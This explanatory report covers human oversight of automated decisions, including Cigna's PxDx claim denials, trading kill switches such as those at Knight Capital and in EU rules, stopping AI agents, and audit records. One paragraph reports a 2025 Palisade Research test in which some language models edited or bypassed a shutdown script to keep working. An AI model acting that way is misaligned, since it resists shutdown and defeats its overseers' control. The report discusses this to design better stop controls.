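In March 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), a system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The software checked claims against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness, and flagged those that didn't match for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, so a company doctor signed the denials, often in batches.

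Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the 4 minutes that the example firm allows for a payment, the same claims would have taken 20,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took 10 seconds. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

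PxDx saved Cigna money by making claims cheaper to deny. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the insurer used to pay many small claims without reviewing them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

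Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the review happens after treatment, nobody loses care. The company also said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

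Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 over its use of an algorithm to deny claims. Their health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors were the ones using the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in March 2025, writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language (quoted in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, Courthouse News, 2025).

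The judge was ruling on whether the case could proceed, not on whether the allegations were true. He let two claims continue, for breach of Cigna's duty to plan members and for unfair competition. He dismissed a third, for wrongly denied benefits, and removed three of the six plaintiffs because PxDx hadn't handled their insurance claims.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said it would show that its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code and coverage policy before signing. The allegation remains unproven. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that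 on 30 October, Cigna members asked a California federal court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

### State laws on insurance denials

Several states have since passed laws on how health insurers use software to decide whether care is medically necessary.

| State | Year passed | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2024 | A physician or other qualified professional must make the decision, and an AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on these grounds |
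| Texas | 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, wholly or partly |
| Maryland | 2025 | An AI tool may not deny, delay or change services, or rely only on data about groups |
| Arizona | 2025 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement |

Laws that only require a doctor to decide might not have changed much at Cigna, where doctors already signed the denials. Arizona's law addresses the alleged problem more directly because it describes what the doctor has to do. None of the four laws sets a minimum review time. That is probably sensible, since some claims are simple, but it means that a regulator would need the insurer's logs to find out what happened.

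The laws also do not apply to many patients. Most Americans with health insurance through work are in plans that their employers fund themselves, and federal law largely prevents states from regulating those plans.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that staff be able to overrule the software's decisions, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. All three approaches depend on people noticing and correcting the software's mistakes, which research suggests they can't do reliably.

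Green's more original argument is that such policies can do harm by reassuring the public and making it easier for an agency to adopt software it couldn't otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that employee a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash.

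If the plaintiffs' account is right, a doctor's signature could have given PxDx this kind of cover. Robodebt shows the limit of reviewing cases one at a time, because an official who carefully checked the arithmetic in every letter would still have approved debts with no legal basis.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision and show by experiment that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the proposal before the agency could use the software. A private firm could apply the first two steps by testing its reviewers on planted errors before launch and showing the results to its risk committee.

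Green's argument seems right about reviewers as a safeguard against faulty software. It is less persuasive as a reason to remove them, which Green doesn't propose. An experiment before launch can measure how well reviewers perform on average, but it can't decide the case of someone whose circumstances nobody thought to include.

### Why people still need someone to appeal to

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the patients whose claims went through PxDx. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Humans decided both appeals, but the reviewer who ruled for him was independent and had the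 full file.

Appeals often succeed elsewhere too. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, gives figures for the private plans in Medicare, the US programme for older people. In 2023 these plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so over 300,000 refusals were reversed. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than average, so the 80% rate can't be applied to all refusals, but some of the refusals that patients didn't appeal were probably wrong too.

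The same newsletter describes how an employer can take away a reviewer's discretion without changing the rules. According to internal documents, naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, set a target of keeping the length of patients' rehabilitation within 1% of the number of days its algorithm predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Reviewers under that pressure may be formally allowed to override the software but afraid to do so.

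Human reviewers also help when a case involves facts the software never received. The Berlin research institute HIIG considers human judgement indispensable for ambiguous loan applications. An applicant to the example firm might have missed several payments while in hospital and since gone back to work. The model receives only the missed payments, but a reviewer can read a letter from the employer and decide how much weight to give it.

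Some arguments for human review don't depend on accuracy. Many people feel that a serious refusal should come from someone who could have listened to them and been persuaded, even if the answer would have been the same. Being heard this way treats them as individuals with their own reasons, not only as members of a statistical group. A 1.2-second review is too short for that, so this argument favors giving fewer people a proper hearing over having someone sign off on every case.

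Accountability also requires a person who can explain the decision and has the power to correct it. The firm can name a reviewer for each contested loan, but that reviewer can answer only for that case. If the same error turns up in 40 appeals, someone more senior has to answer for the model, and the reviewers need a way to report the pattern to that person.

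## Stopping an automated system and falling back safely

If 40 appeals reveal the same error, the software will keep making that error until somebody stops it, even if reviewers decide each appeal fairly. A person or a program has to detect the problem, decide to act, halt new actions, cancel pending ones and switch to a fallback. Later, somebody has to decide when to restart.

Losses build up during the first three steps, so the loss before the system stops is roughly

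loss rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt).

In the fraud attack described earlier, the example firm loses about €550 a minute. If staff take 30 minutes to notice, 10 to decide and 5 to block the payments, it loses almost €25,000. An alarm that went off after 5 minutes would save €13,750, while a switch that worked in 1 minute instead of 5 would save only €2,200. The firm should therefore improve the alarm first.

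Cancelling pending actions can recover some of the loss. After 45 minutes, the gang has made about 310 purchases at €80 each. If the shops haven't yet sent the goods for 100 of them, cancelling those saves €8,000.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the regulator's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

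The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written code to take part. The code ran on a router, which splits each parent order into child orders and sends them to the market. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was complete.

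Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, the reused setting switched on that server's Power Peg code, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The old code handled 212 parent orders and produced 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order. After 45 minutes, Knight had unwanted holdings worth about $3.5 billion and had sold short (sold shares it didn't own) about $3.15 billion of stock. The eventual loss was about $10 million for each of those minutes.

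Knight could have prevented all of this. Between 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff didn't usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace the large ones. They searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

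| Step | What went wrong at Knight | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | A technician missed a server and nobody acted on the emails | A second person to check the release, and error emails sent to the monitoring team |
| Detect | The screen gave no alerts and showed no limits | An automatic alert at the account's $2 million limit |
| Decide | Staff had no procedure for serious incidents | A written rule for when to disconnect a faulty system |
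| Halt | The firm's limits weren't linked to the router | Software that blocks new orders once the firm reaches a total limit |
| Fall back | Staff removed the code that worked | A tested way of returning to an earlier version |

The SEC didn't report how much of the 45 minutes each of these steps took. Since staff saw the positions at the open, they probably spent most of the time finding the cause and deciding what to do. An automatic block would have avoided both delays. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in under a second. A block based on comparing the orders entering and leaving the router would also have worked, since 212 went in and millions came out.

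Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

### Kill functions in EU law

RTS 6 (the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017), the EU standard behind the five order controls, also requires a kill function. A trading firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its orders that haven't yet traded, on any or all of the markets it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This lets it withdraw one algorithm's orders and leave the rest, which would have been hard at Knight.

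Compliance staff must at all times have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. The decision to use it therefore doesn't depend on a trader who may still hope the losses will reverse. The firm also needs a policy for using the function and must test its emergency arrangements every year.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm with several trading systems to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single kill switch, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. If another company runs the algorithm, ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend it without that company's consent or help.

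Exchanges need their own kill function in case a member's fails. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (European Commission, 2017) requires an exchange to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member is technically unable to delete them and asks for help. The exchange must also be able to cancel erroneous duplicate orders and orders left after a suspension.

Cancelling orders alone would have done little for Knight, because cancellation doesn't undo trades and Knight had already made millions of them. An algorithm that is still running can also replace cancelled orders within milliseconds, so a firm has to disconnect the algorithm before cancelling its orders.

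A firm can also use its kill function too late. The Nordic crash of May 2022 began with the mistaken Citigroup basket described earlier. Citigroup's monitoring staff received alerts within seconds of the first order, but the trader took about 14 minutes to cancel the basket.

### Bands and pauses after May 2010

Exchanges can also stop trading automatically when a firm doesn't stop itself. The current US system dates from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Staff of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Share prices were already falling that afternoon when a fund manager's algorithm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index.

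According to extracts in Mother Jones (2010), the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, in 13 minutes. The price fell more than 5% in the last four and a half minutes. Then the Chicago exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the algorithm kept selling until 2:51 pm, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The timing suggests that the pause helped, since the price rose while the algorithm was still selling.

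A market-wide trading halt already existed, but Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, testified that prices hadn't fallen far enough to trigger it. The Dow Jones index was down 9.16% at 2:47 pm, and more than half of that drop had come in the previous five minutes. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they stop trading for the rest of the day.

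The exchanges also began to pause trading in single shares, first through a pilot scheme. According to the SEC, they proposed a replacement called limit up-limit down (LULD) in April 2011. The LULD Plan prevents trades outside a price band around a reference price, which is the average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band for large companies' shares priced above $3 is 5% either side, so such a share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The band is 10% for smaller companies and wider for very cheap shares.

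If the lowest price any seller will accept falls to $23.75, a 15-second clock starts. Trading continues if buyers take all the shares offered at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, within the 15 seconds. Otherwise, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend. The 15 seconds mean a typing error can be corrected without a halt, and the pause gives people time to decide whether the lower price is justified.

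Because the band moves with the average, it catches sudden falls but may miss steady ones. A share that loses 1% a minute falls about 26% in half an hour, but it never triggers a pause because it stays within about 4% of its reference price. The market-wide halt compares prices with the previous day's close, so it would catch a fall like this if enough large companies were affected.

### When the halts added to the disorder

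On 24 August 2015, trading pauses added to the market disruption. The E-Mini had fallen 5% before the stock market opened, the most its exchange allowed, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one, then fell sharply. Traders usually keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but nearly half of those shares didn't start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The article also reports 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each.

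Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a spike in trading volume and a withdrawal by the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell. The pauses didn't start the fall, but the rules for reopening slowed the recovery. The exchange NYSE Arca restricted how far a fund's reopening price could be from its last price. This left many orders unmatched and held back the rebound, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

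The bands were also twice as wide at the open as later in the morning, so prices could fall in bigger steps than they could rise. For example, two falls of 10% would take a fund from $100 to $81. It would then need five rises of up to 5% to get back to $100, possibly with a trading pause between them. Market participants told the SEC that a five-minute pause was too short for the underlying shares to settle, so some funds reopened and quickly stopped again. The head of a brokerage said that professional traders often stayed out of the reopening auctions, which kept the cycle of pauses going, according to SIFMA's summary, *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*.

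ICI, the US fund industry's trade body, argued that the halts worked and blamed the exchanges' uncoordinated reopening for the problems. The industry had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than the funds, but the evidence mostly supports its argument. Market participants also told the SEC that the halts had prevented a significant number of clearly erroneous trades.

NYSE reviewed the day's events and hired the consulting firm McKinsey, which interviewed brokers, fund issuers and professional traders. At the time, other exchanges could resume trading a paused share after ten minutes even if its main exchange wasn't ready. In January 2017, the SEC approved a change, published in the Federal Register (2017), that keeps the share paused until its main exchange has reopened it.

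Investors who expect a halt may also sell early, while they still can. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, and The TRADE reports that falling prices triggered them on the first day. China suspended the system within a week.

### What a stop leaves behind

When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had $6.65 billion of positions to unwind, and their value kept changing. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. A firm that stops halfway through a pair of offsetting trades may face more risk than if it had finished them.

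Stopping payments also does damage. If the example firm refused all payments for an hour, it would turn away about 41,000 honest customers. At an illustrative average fee of €1.50, it would lose about €62,000 in fees to prevent €33,000 of fraud. Some of those customers would be stranded at petrol stations or unable to buy medicine.

A moving machine may have nowhere safe to stop, so its backup controller needs a plan for reaching a safe state. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then began its standard manoeuvre of pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet. Moving out of traffic is usually the right fallback after a collision, but staying still would have been much safer here.

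### Stopping only part of the system

A firm can often respond without stopping everything. Suppose the gang attacking the payment firm uses only electronics shops, which account for 5% of payments. The table uses illustrative figures to compare one hour under each response.

| Response | Extra honest payments refused | Loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | €33,000 |
| Full stop | about 41,000 | €0 |
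| Partial stop: refuse payments to electronics shops | about 1,700 | €0 |
| Reduced limit: €40 a payment at those shops | about 800 | up to €17,000 |
| Return to last month's fraud model | few | €0 if the new model introduced the weakness, otherwise €33,000 |

The partial stop is clearly best here, but it only works if the firm knows where the fraud is. The reduced limit keeps half of the honest purchases going, but its estimated loss would be too low if the gang responded by making more payments. Returning to an earlier version is attractive straight after a release, but it made things worse at Knight, where staff wrongly assumed that the new code was at fault. The firm should keep the previous version ready to run, practise switching back, and check that the old version still works with everything that has changed since.

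If nobody knows the cause, a full stop is more defensible, especially when losses are growing quickly. Knight was losing $10 million a minute and would have done better to disconnect the router first and look for the fault afterwards. The payment firm loses €550 a minute, so it can spend ten minutes finding out which shops the gang is using. The committee should approve these choices in advance, so that the duty manager knows how much loss justifies each response.

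### Deciding when to restart

The example firm's duty manager can stop payments without anyone else's approval, but restarting them requires signatures from both the head of fraud risk and compliance. Before signing, they need to know what caused the problem, or at least be able to leave the affected part switched off. They also need evidence that the repair works, such as the results of replaying the payments that revealed the fault.

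A timer alone is a poor way to decide when to restart a system, as the repeated trading pauses in August 2015 showed. Waiting for a condition, such as a balance between buyers and sellers, is safer, but it can leave the system off for a long time if nobody is responsible for meeting the condition. A firm could combine the two by requiring a decision every hour and keeping the system off until someone approves the restart.

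The backlog can cause a second failure. If half the customers refused during a one-hour full stop try again within ten minutes of the restart, the firm will receive about four times its normal number of payments in those ten minutes. Its fraud service might time out on many of them, and the model might wrongly flag the repeated attempts as another attack. RTS 6 requires trading firms to test their systems each year at twice the highest volume of the previous six months, and a payment firm could sensibly do the same.

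Restarting gradually is also safer. RTS 6 requires trading firms, before they deploy an algorithm, to limit the number of products it trades, the size and number of its orders, its positions and the markets it uses. The payment firm could similarly restart by sending 5% of payments through the repaired system first and comparing the results with those from the fallback.

### Stopping an AI agent

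An AI agent is harder to stop than an order router because it may have started work in several places. Suppose the payment firm runs 20 copies of its complaints agent, and a fault makes each one issue a wrongful €60 refund every minute. The firm then loses €1,200 a minute.

The firm can first revoke the agents' credentials, the digital keys that give them access to other systems, but this may not stop the refunds immediately. Many systems accept a key until it expires and don't check whether anyone has revoked it. If the keys last an hour, the agents could issue up to €72,000 more in refunds after the firm revokes the keys, compared with up to €6,000 if they last five minutes. The firm could stop the refunds sooner by blocking them at the payment gateway, which the agents can't change.

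The firm also has to cancel the agents' tasks. Closing the program that runs an agent may leave behind scheduled jobs, queued requests and other agents that the agent started, some with their own credentials. Staff need a list that links each task to the agent that created it, much as RTS 6 requires trading firms to link each order to an algorithm. They also need their own access to the refund system, because they can't use the agents' revoked credentials to clean up.

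The stop control has to be out of the agent's reach. In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems on a computer with a script that would shut it down before they finished. Some models changed or bypassed the script to keep working, in some runs even after being told to allow the shutdown. Because the models also had instructions to finish the problems, the test doesn't show that they were acting to preserve themselves, and newer models may behave differently. But the workaround was possible only because the models had permission to edit the script. A control that runs on another machine, under credentials the agent doesn't have, would work whatever the agent's reason for resisting shutdown.

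The hardest part is dealing with actions the agent has already sent to outside systems. The firm may be able to recall a refund that the bank hasn't processed, but it can't recall an email, so it has to send a correction. Some tasks will be half finished. For example, the agent may have ordered a replacement card without cancelling the old one. Other times, the agent will have requested a refund and stopped before the bank replied. If it requests the refund again after restarting, the customer may receive the money twice. The firm can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference that the bank uses to reject duplicates, and by checking the bank's records before any agent resumes the task.

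## Records, audits and periodic certification

Staff need a record of every refund a faulty agent requested so they can find the customers it refunded twice. The risk committee needs the same records months later because its members saw none of the decisions. For both purposes, the records must include enough detail beyond the results for someone to work out why the software made each decision.

### What a record has to contain

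In an illustrative case, the example firm declines a €240 payment for a bicycle in March. By the time the customer complains in June, the fraud team has retrained the model three times. If the log contains only "declined, score 84", nobody can tell whether the software followed the rules that applied in March. A record like the following would show whether it did.

| What the record holds | The bicycle payment |
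|---|---|
| Inputs, as the software received them | €240, card first seen today, three attempts in an hour |
| Versions in use | Fraud model 41, rule set 112, sanctions list of 2 March |
| Checks run, with their results | Sanctions: no match. Fraud score: 84, above the cut-off of 80 |
| Result | Declined at 14:02 |
| Override, author and reason | Reviewer 17 allowed another attempt at 14:31, after the customer confirmed the purchase by phone |

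The software has to copy the inputs into the record. If it stored only a link to the card's history, an investigator in June would find three months of later purchases there, and the card would no longer look new.

Each version number should point to a record of the change that created it. For material changes to trading software, the European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

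An AI agent's record also has to show on whose behalf it acted. If a customer complains to one agent, which asks another to issue a refund, a summary such as "the agent refunded €60" does not show who chose the refund or who had the authority to issue it. Besanson records the whole chain, from the person who made the request to the tool that carried it out, with the permissions in force at the time. He also derives the log's format from the list of constraints, so that each new constraint adds an entry to the log.

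### Replaying a decision

Replay means running the recorded inputs through the recorded versions of the model and rules. If the result matches the original, the record is probably complete enough to explain the decision. The example firm could replay 1,000 random decisions every night. A mismatch would often mean that the software had used something it didn't record, such as a supplier's answer about an address. The European Commission similarly requires trading firms to have surveillance systems that can replay orders and trades when staff look for market manipulation.

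Staff can also run old inputs through a new version to see what it would have decided. If June's model gives the bicycle payment a score of 62, the firm would now approve it, but that doesn't mean the firm broke its rules in March. A replay also can't show how people would have reacted to a different decision, such as whether a thief whose payment went through would have tried to buy another bicycle.

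Language models are harder to replay because they can give different answers to the same prompt. The firm can store the refund the agent proposed and replay only the checks on it, which should give the same result every time.

### Altered and missing records

An employee who overrode the system to approve a friend's payment might later want to delete the record of the override. The firm can detect this by giving each record a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint. Any change to an old record then changes its fingerprint and every later one. An employee who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the firm should send the latest one to its outside auditor every day.

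Fingerprints don't help if a record was false when it was written or if the software never wrote it. To find missing records, the firm has to compare its log with someone else's. The European Commission requires trading firms to do this with data from exchanges, brokers and others, and to do it in real time if that data is supplied in real time. If the example firm logs 1,000,000 payments in a day and the card network lists 1,000,150, the extra 150 may have bypassed the checks.

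### How much personal data to keep

A record of 1,000 characteristics at 8 bytes each takes up 8 kilobytes, so the example firm would store about 8 gigabytes a day, or 3 terabytes a year. Storing this much data is cheap, but the records amount to a detailed history of where millions of people shop. The GDPR requires firms to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary.

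Sometimes a firm can record the result of a check instead of the data it checked. The card industry's security standard generally forbids payment firms from keeping a card's three-digit security code after authorisation, but they can record that the code matched.

For other data, a time limit is a reasonable compromise. The firm might keep every input for, say, 18 months, by which time most disputes will have been raised. After that, it would keep only the score, versions and results. It could then still show which rule it applied to the bicycle, but it could not replay the decision.

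Deleting data from a log with fingerprints would look like tampering. The firm can avoid this by encrypting each customer's data in the log and later destroying the key, which makes the data unreadable but leaves the fingerprints intact. Replacing a card number with its fingerprint is much weaker protection. Someone who knows which bank issued a 16-digit card has at most about a billion possible numbers to try, and an ordinary computer can try them all in minutes.

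### Checking records against the constraints

Besanson wrote a prototype program that checks each record against the declared constraints in four ways. For an order of €60,000, it checks that the software evaluated the approval constraint, and did so at a suitable enforcement point rather than only in the agent's prompt. It then checks that the software responded as the constraint requires, here by holding the order for a manager. Finally, it looks for the people and agents behind the order and checks that they have some permissions in common. This last check is rather weak, since the shared permissions might not include placing orders.

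The checker's work grows with the number of records multiplied by the number of constraints. With 50 constraints, the example firm would need 50 million comparisons a day, a small job for a computer. An outside auditor could run the checker without access to the model or its prompts.

The checker found no discrepancies in any of the 50 simulated purchasing runs, as expected, because Besanson built the simulated system to follow the same constraints. A harder test would be to delete some records, alter others and count how many of the changes the checker finds, but he doesn't report one.

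A perfect match doesn't rule out violations. If the approval check misses a large order, as in Besanson's test of unreliable checks, the record will show that the software ran the check and that it didn't trigger, which satisfies the comparisons. Rerunning the check on the recorded amount would reveal this kind of fault, but not a badly chosen rule. Besanson's simulation requires approval for orders above €50,000, while his sample specification also requires it for orders of exactly €50,000, and the checker can't determine which the company meant.

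Besanson accepts that a system with clean records and a legally wrong specification is "auditable but not compliant". Robodebt could have passed a check of its records against its specification, with a complete record for every debt showing that the program had averaged income as instructed. Someone still has to compare a sample of decisions with the law and with what happened to the people affected.

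### How many decisions to check

Auditors who find no errors in n randomly chosen decisions can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Random decisions checked, with no errors | The error rate is below about | Errors a day that the example firm could still be making | Time to check them at 4 minutes each |
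|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 20 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 200 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 2,000 hours |

The formula also gives the number of cases auditors need to check for a given chance of finding an error. If the true error rate is 0.1%, they need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If auditors find one error in 3,000 cases, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and two errors raise it to 0.21%. They shouldn't then add cases until the rate looks better, unless they use a test designed for repeated checking, like the one for approval gaps. Auditors may also miss errors. If they catch only 70%, finding none in 3,000 cases gives an upper limit of 0.14% instead of 0.1%.

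The total number of decisions hardly affects the limit, so 3,000 cases from a quarter's 91 million are as informative about the average error rate as 3,000 from a single day. But the quarterly sample could easily miss a short fault. If a faulty release wrongly refuses 1% of payments for one day, it causes 10,000 errors, and the sample has only a 28% chance of including any of them.

Random sampling is also inefficient when errors are rare and serious. If 200 payments a day involve a near match to the sanctions list, a random sample of 3,000 of that day's payments would include fewer than one of them on average. Auditors could check all 200 in about 13 hours. Sampling by risk also makes sense for overrides and for decisions made just after a release.

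Auditors can't apply the error rate from a risk-based sample to all decisions, so they also need a random sample of the rest. Suppose a firm classes 10,000 of its 1 million daily payments as risky, and auditors find 10 errors in a sample of 500 of them, which suggests about 200 errors a day. If they find none in 1,500 of the other 990,000 payments, those could still contain up to 1,980 errors a day, so most of the uncertainty is in the payments not classed as risky.

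### The chief executive's certificate

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the US rule on brokers' access to markets, requires each broker to review its market-access business at least once a year, following written procedures, to make sure that its controls are effective overall. The broker must also deal promptly with any problems. The chief executive, or an equivalent officer, then certifies that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The broker must keep the certificate and the documentation of each review.

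The certificate gives the chief executive a reason to ask questions before signing, but it can become a formality. In March 2012, Knight Capital's chief executive signed one stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but omitting the required statement that its controls did comply. According to the SEC's later order against Knight, the omission was a drafting mistake that he hadn't noticed. Correct wording wouldn't have prevented the faulty release that August, but if he had asked for evidence behind each statement, he might have learned that the firm's limits weren't linked to its router.

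In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA describes firms that failed to document the annual review, for example by keeping no inventory of the systems, controls and thresholds they had reviewed. Without one, the chief executive could certify a control that nobody had examined. Some firms couldn't show why their limits were reasonable, and some had left certain order types out of their price checks. Others relied on separate risk systems without considering the combined total, such as all the messages one customer sent through different connections. FINRA doesn't report how many firms had each problem, so the list is more useful for planning a review than for judging the industry.

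FINRA suggests testing whether hard blocks trigger when they should. The payment firm could do this every week by adding an invented name to its own copy of the sanctions list and sending a test payment to that name.

The SEC estimates that complying with the whole rule, including the annual review, takes each of about 500 brokers a modest 160 hours a year, or 80,000 hours in total (Federal Register, 2025). At about $448 an hour, that is roughly $72,000 per broker, plus $20,500 for hardware and software. The SEC made the estimate under a paperwork law, so it may leave out much of the work of running the controls. By comparison, the example firm's auditors would need 200 hours for the sample of 3,000 payments alone.

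### The EU's annual self-assessment

In the EU, Article 9 of RTS 6 divides the annual check among several groups. The risk management function must write a validation report with help from technical staff. The report covers the firm's algorithms and trading systems, its approval process, its plans for handling disruption and its overall compliance. Internal audit, if the firm has one, must audit the report, and senior management must approve it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies.

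ESMA expects the firm to state whether it complies with each article of RTS 6 and give a clear reason for its overall conclusion. It also expects national regulators to look at how the assessment deals with AI.

An article-by-article report is harder to approve without thinking than a one-page certificate, and internal auditors may catch mistakes that the risk staff missed. However, neither the US rule nor the EU rule specifies how many past decisions to examine, so two identical statements of compliance could be based on very different evidence.

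### One page for the committee

Each quarter, the example firm's risk committee could receive one page with the five figures most likely to change its decisions, shown here with illustrative values. It doesn't need the full audit file every quarter.

| Figure | Previous quarter | This quarter | What the committee might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits hit | Fraud losses above €30,000 on 2 days | 9 days | Lower the fraud cut-off |
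| Overrides | Reviewers reversed 9% of the software's recommendations | 4% | Stop escalating types of payment that reviewers almost never reverse |
| Missed escalations | 1 in a random sample of 3,000 | 3 in 3,000 | Lower the threshold for sending a payment to a person |
| Time to stop | 20 minutes | 45 minutes | Add an automatic limit on approvals per minute |
| Unresolved errors | 6, affecting 400 customers | 4, affecting 9,000 customers | Suspend the rule behind the largest error |

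The nine days over the limit may understate the problem, because customers are still disputing payments from the last few weeks. A quarter with no limits hit might not be good news either, since the limit could be too loose or the check could have stopped running.

Overrides can fall because the software has improved or because reviewers defer to it more, so the committee should find out which before it cuts the number of reviews.

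To estimate how many escalations the software misses, auditors read a random sample of the payments it decided alone. Three missed escalations in 3,000 payments suggest about 1,000 a day, although the true number could be as high as 2,600. The rise from one missed escalation in the earlier sample to three in the later one could easily be chance. If the error rate hadn't changed, at least three of the four errors would fall in the later sample 31% of the time. The committee should ask for a larger sample before it pays for more reviewers.

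Time to stop should run from the first wrong decision to the last. If a faulty rule starts making wrong decisions at 10:00, an alarm sounds at 10:30 and staff stop the software at 10:45, measuring from the alarm would give 15 minutes instead of 45. In a quarter without an incident, the figure has to come from a drill, and staff who know about the drill in advance will probably respond faster than usual.

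The number of unresolved errors fell from six to four while the number of customers affected rose from 400 to 9,000, so the error count alone would have been misleading. Staff can also lower the count by closing cases without fixing the cause. Reporting the age of the oldest error would help the committee notice a serious problem that stays open between meetings.

The head of fraud risk shouldn't prepare this page alone, because most of the figures reflect on their own work. Internal audit could choose the samples and calculate the time to stop. The committee should also agree beforehand what would make it act. For instance, more than five days over the loss limit could trigger a review of the cut-off. Otherwise, members will be tempted to excuse each bad figure at the meeting.
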